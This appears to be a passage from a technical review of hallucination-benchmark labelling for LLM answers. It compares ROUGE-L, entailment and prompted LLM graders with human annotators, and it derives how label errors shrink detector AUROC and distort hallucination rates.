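- A lenient policy labels them not hallucinated. This fits factual correctness, but a detector that notices the omission loses points for flagging it.
- A third class keeps them separate, and the benchmark leaves them out of the main score or reports them on their own.
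- Partial credit places them between correct and wrong answers.

The label given to partial answers can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a benchmark has 500 correct answers, 200 partial ones and 300 wrong ones. Detector A looks for false statements and gives partial answers the same range of scores as correct ones. Detector B looks for gaps in the model's knowledge and gives partial answers the same range of scores as wrong ones. A scores a wrong answer above a correct one 90% of the time, and B does so 85% of the time.

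| Policy | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Third class, left out | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Partial credit | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The first three rows are AUROCs. With the strict policy, for example, Detector A's AUROC is (300 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.5) / 500, because it doesn't distinguish partial answers from correct ones. Ordinary AUROC compares only two groups, so it can't treat partial answers as a third. The last row instead gives the share of correctly ordered pairs among all pairs of answers from different groups.

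None of the labels in this example is a mistake, but strict labels favour Detector B and lenient ones favour Detector A, so a yes/no label for partial answers is never neutral. Leaving out partial answers avoids choosing a side, but it removes a fifth of the answers and hides the main difference between the detectors. Partial credit requires a scale, and someone has to decide, for example, whether naming two of the three Brontës deserves more credit than giving the year of a date without the day.

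For a benchmark of factual correctness, a third class is probably the best default for partial answers, as it is for refusals. The paper can then report results under both the strict and the lenient policy. If the ranking changes between them, readers should know that it depends on how partial answers are counted.

A limit on answer length can produce partial answers too. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, 258 of the 900 answers reached the limit and stopped mid-text, including 192 on TruthfulQA. The researchers labelled these answers as they were and marked them in the published dataset, so others can analyse them separately.

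### Faulty references

Sometimes a correct answer gets the wrong label because the reference is wrong. Li, Mondal and colleagues print a sample NQ-Open question about who won the American League East, a baseball division, in 2017. The references are the Yankees and the Houston Astros, but the Boston Red Sox won, and the Astros don't play in that division. A labeller that relies on these references will label "the Boston Red Sox" hallucinated and "the Yankees" correct.

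Other reference answers were once correct but are now out of date. Kamalloo and colleagues mention a question about the latest series of *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. The correct answer changed each time a new series began.

Ambiguous questions are harder to repair. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson. Kamalloo and colleagues count this as wrong because he won in 1976. But he won for a film released in 1975, so the answer is right if the question means the year of the film. The study's two annotators disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 answers (13.6%), mostly on questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date.

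SimpleQA was supposed to avoid these problems. As *HalluLens* (2025) summarises its criteria, each question should have a single answer that doesn't change over time and has evidence to support it. Haas and colleagues still found many faults when they compared the references with web sources and the output of models with search tools:

| Check | Questions before | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
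| Non-numeric: ambiguous question or conflicting sources | 1,218 | 101 | 8.3% |
| Numeric: sources more than 5% away from the reference | 1,117 | 44 | 3.9% |

Together, the two checks removed 145 of the 1,218 questions, or 11.9%. This figure is not an error rate for SimpleQA as a whole, because Haas and colleagues had earlier favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. A wrong reference makes a question look difficult, because correct answers don't match it, so this selection probably concentrated the faulty entries. But the figure leaves out questions that they kept after correcting the reference.

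By contrast, the 493 unmatched answers in the NQ-Open audit show how incomplete the references were for exact matching, not how many of those answers were false. Neither figure is a safe estimate for TriviaQA.

Faulty references make hallucinated labels less reliable as models improve, so a reference list that was good enough for a weak model can be a poor one for a strong model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 references are wrong and no model answer matches them. If a model answers 40% of the questions correctly, 620 of its answers are labelled hallucinated, and 20 of those (3%) are correct. If a model answers 90% correctly, 145 are labelled hallucinated, and 45 of those (31%) are correct.

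Reading every entry takes a long time, but other models can pick out the ones most worth checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four models to flag suspected label errors and ambiguous cases in fact-checking datasets, then checked the flagged cases by hand. The same approach should work for question answering, as long as a person makes the final decision. It will miss wrong labels when the models all make the same mistake.

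### A check for each type

| Answer type | Usual error | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or alias | false positive | read answers with a low similarity score that a grader accepts |
| Different format for a date, number or unit | false positive | convert both texts to one format before comparing them |
| True extra detail | false positive | remove the addition and label the answer again |
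| Less detail than the reference | false positive if the question doesn't ask for the rest | compare the answer with the question, not only with the reference |
| Correct answer missing from the list | false positive | look up "hallucinated" answers that several models give |
| Near miss | false negative | compare numbers, names and dates separately from the other words |
| Negation | either | find pairs in which only one text contains "no", "not" or "never" |
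| Right core answer with a false detail | false negative | look up the added names, dates and numbers |
| Several guesses | false negative if the answer asserts a wrong one | find answers that give more than one name, date or number where the question asks for one |
| Partial answer | depends on the policy | count the items that the question asks for and the answer gives |
| Faulty reference | either | look up questions on which several models agree with each other but not with the reference |

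## How far automatic labels agree with people

To find out how often automatic labels are wrong, people have to label the same answers. Three studies did this for questions with short reference answers, and in all three a prompted grader came closer to the human labels than ROUGE-L did at its usual thresholds.

| | Valjakka and colleagues | *The Illusion of Progress* | Santilli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
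| Answers | 900 | 200 | 450 |
| Answering models | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Questions | TriviaQA, HotpotQA, TruthfulQA | NQ-Open | TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA |
| People per answer | one, and a second for a third of the answers | three | four |
| Human standard | factual correctness | correct, incorrect or refusal | correct, with extra detail allowed unless it contradicts |

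The studies also selected their answers in different ways, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

### How well people agree with each other

People make labelling mistakes too, which limits how closely any automatic labeller can match them. Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions at random, about 100 from each dataset. One person labelled all three models' answers to every question, and the researchers used these 900 labels as the standard. A second person independently labelled the three answers to 100 of the questions.

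The two gave the same label to 271 of those 300 answers, for a kappa of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). They disagreed on 6 of 102 HotpotQA answers, 9 of 99 TriviaQA answers and 14 of 99 TruthfulQA answers. Some disagreement is expected on TruthfulQA because its questions, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, often have no single fact as the answer.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often each person was wrong. Suppose both have the same error rate e and make their mistakes independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

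2e(1 − e) = 29/300

e ≈ 0.05

A perfect labeller would then disagree with the main annotator on about 5% of the answers and have a kappa of about 0.90. If the two people sometimes made the same mistake, for example because they consulted the same web page, their error rates would be higher.

The three annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80. They were unpaid volunteers whom the researchers knew personally.

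### Formulas and entailment

The table gives the kappas between the automatic labels and the main annotator's. For the similarity scores, Valjakka and colleagues chose thresholds on other answers by the same model, which is the fairer of the two tests described earlier. For the entailment model, the table shows kappas with the usual threshold of 0.5 and with the threshold that worked best on the same answers.

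| Labeller | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Entailment, threshold 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Entailment, best threshold | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

A kappa of about 0.4 still leaves many wrong labels. The published error counts add up to 258 mislabelled answers out of 900, or 29%, for ROUGE-L. Labelling every answer as correct would have mislabelled 401, or 45%.

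BERTScore was no better overall, although it compares meanings as well as words. Two other scores, METEOR and BARTScore, gave average kappas between 0.34 and 0.41 even with the best threshold for each model. Switching formulas therefore seems to help little with answers like these.

At the usual threshold, the entailment model was barely better than chance. It produced 468 false positives and only 6 false negatives, as expected from a faithfulness test. With the threshold lowered to 0.01, it performed about as well as the formulas. But a threshold that low accepts answers with only a 1% estimated probability of being entailed, so the labels no longer reflect what the method was designed to test.

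### The 200 answers in *The Illusion of Progress*

This study compared two automatic labelling methods, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and grading by GPT-4o-mini. It counted refusals as incorrect in the human labels, as it did elsewhere.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

The paper's discussion of these results contradicts its table. According to the discussion, ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations, while the grader has much higher recall. The table, which matches the abstract, shows the same recall for both and low precision for ROUGE.

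The table is also consistent with itself. Its figures fit a sample in which people labelled 70 of the 200 answers hallucinated, and the last column then matches Cohen's kappa:

| | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 67 | 67 |
| False positives | 100 | 24 |
| False negatives | 3 | 3 |
| True negatives | 30 | 106 |

ROUGE-L and the grader each caught 67 of the 70 hallucinated answers. But of the 130 answers that people accepted, ROUGE-L rejected 100 and the grader rejected 24.

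These error rates apply only to the sample, not to NQ-Open as a whole, because the researchers deliberately favoured answers on which ROUGE-L and the grader disagreed. When two labellers disagree on a yes/no label, one of them must be wrong, so a sample with many disagreements contains more errors than a random one.

The sample includes some answers on which the two labellers agreed, although an appendix gives the impression that it contains only disagreements. If the labellers had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have caught each hallucination, and their recalls would add up to 1, which the recalls in the table do not. Given the counts above, the labellers disagreed on between 76 and 130 answers.

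They also show which labeller people agreed with more often. ROUGE-L made 76 more errors than the grader, so the human label must have matched the grader's in at least 103 of 130 disagreements, or 79%. If the sample contained fewer disagreements, the share would be higher. This is better evidence for preferring the grader than the precision figures are, because it covers only the answers on which the two labellers disagreed.

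The same paper also compares ROUGE-L's labels with the grader's on a full set of answers, which gives a rough estimate of ROUGE-L's precision. When Mistral-7B's prompt contained no examples, precision averaged 0.63 over three datasets. With examples, which led to shorter answers, it averaged 0.74. The grader also makes mistakes, so these figures don't replace a comparison with people, but they suggest that 0.40 is unusually low because of how the researchers chose the sample.

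### Why ROUGE-L seems to make opposite errors

ROUGE-L produced almost only false positives in *The Illusion of Progress*, but mostly false negatives in the study by Valjakka and colleagues. The thresholds explain most of the difference:

| Answers | Threshold | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, NQ-Open sample | 0.3 | 77% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B, three datasets | about 0.07 | 15% | 51% |
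| Gemma-2-9B, three datasets | about 0.07 | 14% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B, three datasets | about 0.03 | 8% | 53% |

Raising the threshold can change labels from "correct" to "hallucinated" but never the reverse, so false positives can only increase and false negatives can only decrease.

At a threshold of 0.3, the length penalty produces many false positives, while at 0.03 or 0.07 a wrong answer can pass by sharing a common word with the reference. Tuning led to these low thresholds because higher ones would have rejected too many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

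The two studies don't conflict, because whether ROUGE-L is too strict or too lenient depends on the threshold and the length of the answer.

In the study by Santilli and colleagues, the prompted grader and AlignScore agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Most of the other word-overlap and embedding scores agreed poorly, and some not at all.

AlignScore's high rank shows that a trained model can match human labels well without a grading prompt, at least when answers are brief. The prompted grader was Qwen2.5-72B, using Farquhar and colleagues' prompt. It belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the answers, so shared knowledge may have affected its labels, but this can't explain AlignScore's high rank.

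### What changes when the prompt changes

The graders in the study by Valjakka and colleagues ranged from small open models to some of the strongest commercial models in early 2026. Each grader labelled all 900 answers twice, once with the faithfulness prompt and once with the factual-correctness prompt. The human labels are based on factual correctness. Each cell gives the kappas for answers by Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, in that order.

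| Grader | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31, 0.24, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.77, 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53, 0.50, 0.19 | 0.76, 0.77, 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54, 0.59, 0.39 | 0.66, 0.69, 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57, 0.46, 0.38 | 0.59, 0.62, 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.48, 0.61, 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37, 0.23, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.47, 0.22 |

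The factual-correctness prompt raised agreement in 19 of the 21 combinations of grader and answering model. Both exceptions involve Llama-3-8B, which went from flagging too many answers to missing most of the hallucinations.

Changing the prompt affected GPT-5.4 the most. On Mistral-7B's answers, its kappa rose from 0.02 with the faithfulness prompt to 0.62 with the other prompt, although the model, the answers and the references stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7 was near 0.7 with either prompt. Testing only Claude could therefore suggest that the wording hardly matters, and testing only GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt could suggest that graders don't work.

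The commercial graders' kappas ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 with the extended prompt, which adds rules for unusual references, and from 0.60 to 0.78 with the simpler factual-correctness prompt.

Valjakka and colleagues conclude that every automatic method agreed with a person substantially less than a second person did. This is clearly true of the formulas but slightly overstated for the best graders. With the factual-correctness prompt, Claude disagreed with the main annotator on 112 of the 900 answers (12%), for an overall kappa of 0.75. The second person disagreed on 10% of a smaller set, and the confidence interval for that person's kappa includes 0.75.

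Some of Claude's 112 disagreements with the annotator are probably the annotator's mistakes. If the annotator was wrong on 5% of the answers, as estimated above, and Claude's errors were independent of the annotator's, Claude's error rate would be about 8%. This calculation depends on strong assumptions, but it shows why Claude's rate of disagreement with the human labels is not quite the same as its error rate.

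### Separating the criterion from the format

As described earlier, Valjakka and colleagues used four prompts to separate the effect of the criterion from that of the decision tree and the rest of the structure. GPT-5-mini graded the 900 answers with all four in one run, in mixed order. These are the kappas:

| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
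| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion while keeping the format the same raised kappa by 0.305 in the short prompts (95% confidence interval 0.240 to 0.369) and by 0.434 in the structured prompts (95% confidence interval 0.371 to 0.494).

The format changes across each row. The decision tree raised kappa by only 0.025 for factual correctness, with an interval that reaches down to zero, and lowered it by 0.104 for faithfulness. The structure alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

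The separation isn't perfect. Only the faithfulness prompts forbid outside knowledge, so changing the criterion also changes what the grader may use. The structured faithfulness prompt also has a somewhat clearer definition than the short one. The test used only one grader, and the size of the effect may differ for others, as Claude's results suggest.

With the structured factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini made 56 false positives and 60 false negatives. These nearly cancel out, so it labelled 44.1% of the answers hallucinated, while the person labelled 44.6%. But their labels differed on 116 answers, or 13%. A hallucination rate that matches the human one is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right.

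### Removing the extra detail

Valjakka and colleagues tested the faithfulness prompt on 140 answers that both annotators had accepted, so any "hallucinated" label was a false positive. Removing true additions from the answers cut the false-positive rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cut each answer down to the part that responded to the question. It was allowed to delete words but not to add, change or reorder them. People then compared the short versions with the originals, without seeing the references or the grader's labels, and rejected two that changed the core answer. The remaining 138 averaged 16 words, down from 48.

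GPT-5-mini graded both versions and labelled 73 of the original answers as hallucinated, but only 32 of the short ones. One answer whose label changed contained the correct fact that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, and the added detail that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria.

The researchers tested whether this could be chance using McNemar's test, which uses only the answers whose label changed. If deleting the additions had no effect, labels should change in each direction about equally often. The actual split was 45 to 4, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in a billion trials.

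After the deletions, 28 of the 73 false positives remained. Some of these may still contain additions, because the people who checked the short versions only had to confirm that the core answer was intact. The deletions also made the answers much shorter, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of unsupported claims from that of length. Adding words that the reference supports would be a useful comparison.

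### Long answers

Agreement fell steadily as answers got longer, even with the factual-correctness prompt. The three best graders, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, disagreed with the main annotator at similar rates:

| Answers | Disagreement with the main annotator |
|---|---|
| up to 32 tokens | 4–5% |
| complete, 96 tokens or more | 18–19% |
| cut off at the length limit | 20–23% |

Complete answers of 96 tokens or more have nearly the same disagreement rate as answers cut off mid-text, so the cut-off is probably not the main problem. The other four graders also disagreed more often on longer answers.

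A second person had less trouble with them. In the table below, the second person's kappas are based on the 300 answers that both people labelled, and the others are based on all 900.

| Labeller | Complete answers | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Second person | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The best automatic graders did almost as well as the second person on complete answers. The gap was much wider on answers that were cut off, but only 87 of those were labelled twice, so the second person's figure for them is uncertain.

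There are several possible reasons. A long answer contains more claims for the grader to judge correctly. The main annotator also has to check them all and may miss a false detail that the grader notices. Most of the answers that reached the limit were responses to TruthfulQA questions, on which the two people also disagreed most often. The study didn't vary the length of answers to the same questions while keeping their claims fixed, so it doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

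A grader that mislabels only 5% of short answers may mislabel a much larger share of paragraph-length ones, so benchmark builders shouldn't use its error rate on short answers as an estimate for long ones.

### A test that every grader passed

Before the main experiment, Valjakka and colleagues tested seven graders on six simple cases, using the factual-correctness prompt. The cases included a correct answer with a true addition, a correct answer with a false addition and a refusal. Every grader got all six right, but their agreement with people on the real answers ranged from a kappa of 0.22 to 0.78.

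Six cases are too few to rule out a high error rate. A grader that gets 39% of such cases wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting all six right. Llama-3-8B passed this test but then disagreed with the person on 119 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers (40%).

The simple cases can show that a grader understands the instructions, but not that it knows enough to check the details in real answers.

Agreement between graders is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because graders often make the same errors. With factual-correctness prompts, the commercial graders agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.78 and with the person at an average of about 0.71. The 0.78 figure is somewhat inflated because it seems to include GPT-5-mini twice, with different prompts.

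### Why some studies report much higher agreement

*HALP* (2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It reports 97% agreement between its grader and people on 200 items. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the best graders agreed with the main annotator on 86–88% of the answers. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap without either study being wrong.

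Answer length plausibly affects how often automatic labels agree with people. On answers of up to 32 tokens, the three best automatic graders in the study by Valjakka and colleagues agreed with the human grader 95–96% of the time, close to the figure in *HALP*. An answer that only has to name an object or a colour gives a grader few claims to judge.

The statistic matters too. If two labellers call the same share of answers hallucinated and agree on 97% of them, their kappa depends on that share:

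| Share of answers labelled hallucinated | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.68 |

An agreement percentage is hard to interpret without the share of answers that were hallucinated. The sample size also adds some uncertainty. With 200 items, 97% agreement means six disagreements, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99%.

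The agreement rate depends on which answers are sampled. *The Illusion of Progress* favoured difficult cases, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 173 of the 200 answers, or 86.5%. It would probably have agreed more often on a random sample. A sample with many obvious cases would raise the rate.

People and graders also have to apply the same criterion, and that criterion has to match what the benchmark is meant to measure. If both count unsupported additions as hallucinations, they can agree almost perfectly and still produce poor labels for factual correctness. High agreement shows only that the grader reproduces the human labels in the sample.

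Valjakka and colleagues cite *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *The Illusion of Progress* for the finding that automatic metrics that agree poorly with human judgments of fact can overstate progress or rank methods wrongly. This finding fits the results for ROUGE-L and entailment better than those for a well-prompted grader, so a single agreement figure cannot describe all automatic labels.

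### How far the results carry over

All the answers in the three main studies come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, most released in 2024. Larger and newer models get more of these questions right, and their remaining errors may be harder to spot. They may also write longer answers. The results on length suggest that this would lower agreement, but these data are not enough to calculate by how much.

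The questions are in English and have short references. A grader would probably miss more false details in a language it handles less well. The results also provide little evidence about summaries or answers based on retrieved documents, where faithfulness is usually the right criterion.

The study by Valjakka and colleagues has the most detailed results, but they depend heavily on one annotator. The researchers didn't settle the 29 disagreements with the second annotator or correct the main labels afterwards. They also allowed annotators to use AI tools for fact-checking, though not as the only basis for a label. If an annotator accepted a false claim because an AI tool had confirmed it, a grader that made the same mistake would appear to be right.

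Nobody labelled the 900 answers by hand for faithfulness to the reference answers. The low kappas under the faithfulness prompt show that its labels are a poor measure of factual correctness, but they don't show that the graders judged faithfulness badly. GPT-5.4 could still be a better grader than Claude for a benchmark meant to measure faithfulness.

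## What independent label errors do to a detector's score

Even the best graders disagreed with a person on about one answer in eight. How such errors affect a detector's AUROC depends on which answers are mislabelled. In the simplest case, the errors are independent of the detector, meaning that the labeller is as likely to mislabel a truly correct answer with a high detector score as one with a low score, and the same holds for truly hallucinated answers. This assumption can fail when errors depend on answer length, because many detectors also respond to length.

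Take a batch of 1,000 answers, of which 400 are hallucinated. The labeller has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%:

| | Truly hallucinated | Truly correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled hallucinated** | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| **Labelled correct** | 40 | 480 | 520 |

A benchmark calculates AUROC by comparing the answers in the top row with those in the bottom row. What matters is therefore how many wrong answers each row contains:

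- a is the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are correct, here 120/480 = 0.25.
- b is the share of answers labelled correct that are hallucinated, here 40/520 = 0.077.

These are not the false-positive and false-negative rates, which divide the same errors by the column totals.

### Four kinds of pairs

Draw one answer at random from each row. Write A for the detector's true AUROC, the one it would get with perfect labels. The pair falls into one of four cases:

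| Answer labelled hallucinated | Answer labelled correct | Share of pairs | In this batch | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinated | correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 69.2% | A |
| correct | correct | a(1 − b) | 23.1% | 0.5 |
| hallucinated | hallucinated | (1 − a)b | 5.8% | 0.5 |
| correct | hallucinated | ab | 1.9% | 1 − A |

When both answers are correct, or both hallucinated, either one is equally likely to score higher, because the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the scores. When both labels are wrong, the pair is the wrong way round, and a good detector usually loses it. Adding up the cases gives

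measured AUROC = A(1 − a)(1 − b) + 0.5[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] + (1 − A)ab

= A(1 − a − b) + (a + b)/2

= 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

So label errors shrink the amount by which the detector's AUROC exceeds 0.5 by the factor 1 − a − b, which is 0.673 in this batch. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.736 on average, and one with 0.75 scores 0.668.

The better detector still ranks first, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.067. Detecting the smaller gap as reliably as the original one takes about 2.2 times as many answers (1/0.673²). The true figure is probably a little higher, because AUROC also varies more from sample to sample when it is closer to 0.5.

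The ranking of detectors holds as long as a + b is less than 1. At exactly 1, the two rows contain the same mixture of answers, so every detector scores 0.5 on average. Above 1, the ranking reverses.

Cohen's kappa gives a quick estimate of the factor 1 − a − b, and equals it when the labeller and the person mark the same number of answers as hallucinated. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 with the factual-correctness prompt marked 397 of the 900 answers as hallucinated and the person marked 401, and both kappa and the factor come to 0.75. If the person was always right and Claude's errors were independent, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.76.

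The shortcut fails when the two counts are far apart. GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt had a kappa of 0.02 on Mistral-7B's answers, but a was 0.48 and b was 0, which gives a factor of 0.52. Even so, the grader labelled only three answers correct, and an AUROC based on so few is mostly due to chance.

### The formula in the literature

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this result in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, for any scoring method and any two groups that errors have mixed in this way. They were interested in what it meant for training. Because the formula preserves the order of scoring methods, a method that maximises AUROC on labels containing errors also maximises it on the correct labels, at least with unlimited data.

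When a detector is trained on a benchmark's labels, independent errors in those labels act much like a loss of data, which hurts most when the training set is small. Menon and colleagues flipped 20% of the positive and 40% of the negative training labels in several standard datasets, then tested on clean labels. AUROC fell only from 0.991 to 0.988 on MNIST, a large set of handwritten digits, but from 0.975 to 0.951 on a smaller set of spam emails.

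Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derived the symmetric case for language models. If each label flips with probability p, then

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

This is the general formula with a = b = p. The two shares are equal here only when half the answers are hallucinated, and the proof assumes that half are.

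Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, reached the same result by calculating how far e random label errors among N answers move a detector's score, A. For balanced data the expected shift is (e/N)|2A − 1|, which matched their simulations with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels wrong. They call label noise a "quality-dependent compressor" because it barely changes scores near 0.5 and lowers the highest scores most.

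These formulas average over many possible sets of errors, but a real benchmark has only one. Amit and colleagues also show that in a balanced set of N answers, e errors can change AUROC by at most about 2e/N. With 10 errors in 1,000 answers, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 loses 0.007 on average and about 0.02 at worst.

### The same labeller on another dataset

Suppose the same labeller, with error rates of 20% and 10%, labels 1,000 answers from a stronger model, of which only 100 are hallucinated. The labeller marks 90 of those as hallucinated, along with 180 of the 900 correct answers. Two-thirds of the answers labelled hallucinated are now correct, so a is 0.667, while b is 10/730, or 0.014.

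The factor drops to 0.320. The detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.612, and the one with 0.75 scores 0.580. Detecting the gap as reliably as with perfect labels would take roughly ten times as many answers.

In general, if π is the share of answers that are truly hallucinated, f the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate,

a = (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + π(1 − m)]

b = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

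With f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the distortion is mildest when neither group is rare:

| Truly hallucinated | a | b | 1 − a − b | 0.85 becomes | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.667 | 0.014 | 0.320 | 0.612 | 0.580 |
| 40% | 0.250 | 0.077 | 0.673 | 0.736 | 0.668 |
| 70% | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.687 | 0.741 | 0.672 |
| 90% | 0.024 | 0.529 | 0.446 | 0.656 | 0.612 |

Real benchmarks cover much of this range. In the question-answering experiments of Ielanskyi and colleagues, graders accepted between 54% of the answers (Llama-3 8B on CoQA) and 96% (Qwen2.5 32B on SQuAD). If those shares were right and 10% of the labels then flipped at random, the symmetric formula would reduce a detector's score from 0.85 to 0.78 in both cases. The general formula also gives 0.78 for CoQA, but 0.60 for SQuAD.

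A detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 on two datasets can score 0.74 on one and 0.61 on the other because label errors lower the two scores by different amounts. A reader who sees only the measured scores may wrongly conclude that the detector doesn't generalise. For the same reason, a detector can seem to get worse as the answering model improves.

Averaging over datasets can even change the ranking. The example below uses the batch with 40% hallucinated answers and the batch with 10%:

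| | 40% hallucinated | 10% hallucinated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, true AUROC | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| Detector B, true AUROC | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.790 |
| Detector A, measured | 0.736 | 0.564 | 0.650 |
| Detector B, measured | 0.702 | 0.589 | 0.646 |

The scores on each dataset rank the detectors correctly, but the average scores don't, because the label errors shrink B's lead on the second dataset more than A's lead on the first. Papers often report such averages. For example, Santilli and colleagues average over four datasets and four models. Ielanskyi and colleagues instead combine results with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Their ratings depend only on which of two detectors wins on a given dataset and model, which avoids the problem but ignores how large each win is.

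### "Unbiased" and "biased"

Ielanskyi and colleagues prove that independent label errors bias AUROC in the usual statistical sense, meaning that the estimate is wrong on average. Santilli and colleagues seem to contradict this when they call AUROC under such errors "noisy but unbiased". With a million answers instead of 1,000, the detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would still score about 0.736.

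Santilli and colleagues appear to mean that the errors favour no detector over another, since their appendix derives the four cases and describes the result as "biased toward 0.5". So the papers agree on the mathematics. On a single dataset, detectors can be compared fairly, but their scores are wrong.

The paper's appendix is also misleading because it uses the names "FPR" and "FNR" for the quantities called b and a here, which are shares of the assigned labels. Anyone who puts ordinary error rates into the formula gets a factor of 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.70 for both batches. That is close to the correct value of 0.673 for the first batch, but more than double the correct value of 0.320 for the second.

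Using several graders doesn't necessarily correct a score that is too low, either. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately from each grader's labels and averaging the results. They found that the standard deviation of AUROC could reach 0.04 with one grader and roughly halved with four. But by their formula, random errors pull each grader's AUROC towards 0.5, so the average is also too low.

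Taking a majority vote on the labels before calculating the AUROC removes some of the errors. In the earlier example of three independent graders, each wrong 10% of the time, the vote cut the error rate to 2.8%. On a balanced set, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.83 against the majority labels, while the mean of the three separate AUROCs would be 0.78.

### Hallucination rates and other scores

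The labeller in the first batch reports a hallucination rate of 48% when the truth is 40%. In the second it reports 27% instead of 10%. The measured rate is

π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel only when two-thirds of the answers are hallucinated. Above that point, the measured hallucination rate is too low. The errors also multiply the difference between the two batches by 1 − f − m, or 0.70, which shrinks it from 30 percentage points to 21. The ordinary error rates are therefore the right ones to use here.

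Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the detector's precision over all levels of recall. A detector that scores answers at random gets an area about equal to the share of answers labelled hallucinated. Label errors can therefore raise a poor detector's area while lowering a good one's:

| Truly hallucinated | Random detector, true | Random detector, measured | Perfect detector, true | Perfect detector, measured |
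|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Label errors can also change how detectors rank by this area. In the batch with 100 hallucinated answers, suppose Detector C puts 50 of them at the top and scores everything else at random, while Detector D scatters all 100 through its top 170 answers. C is slightly ahead with perfect labels, at 0.60 to 0.59, but D leads with the labeller's errors, at 0.45 to 0.43.

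*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* offers a test on real answers. The paper took a benchmark of answers based on source documents, with labels from people, and flipped 15% of the test labels at random. It measured accuracy and F1, here calculated from the detector's precision and recall:

| Detector | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | F1, clean labels | F1, flipped labels |
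|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 0.757 | 0.578 | 0.675 | 0.611 |
| Prompted model | 0.749 | 0.664 | 0.694 | 0.609 |
| Prompted model with examples | 0.738 | 0.656 | 0.692 | 0.613 |
| Prompted model, optimised prompt | 0.718 | 0.648 | 0.670 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.605 | 0.663 | 0.620 |

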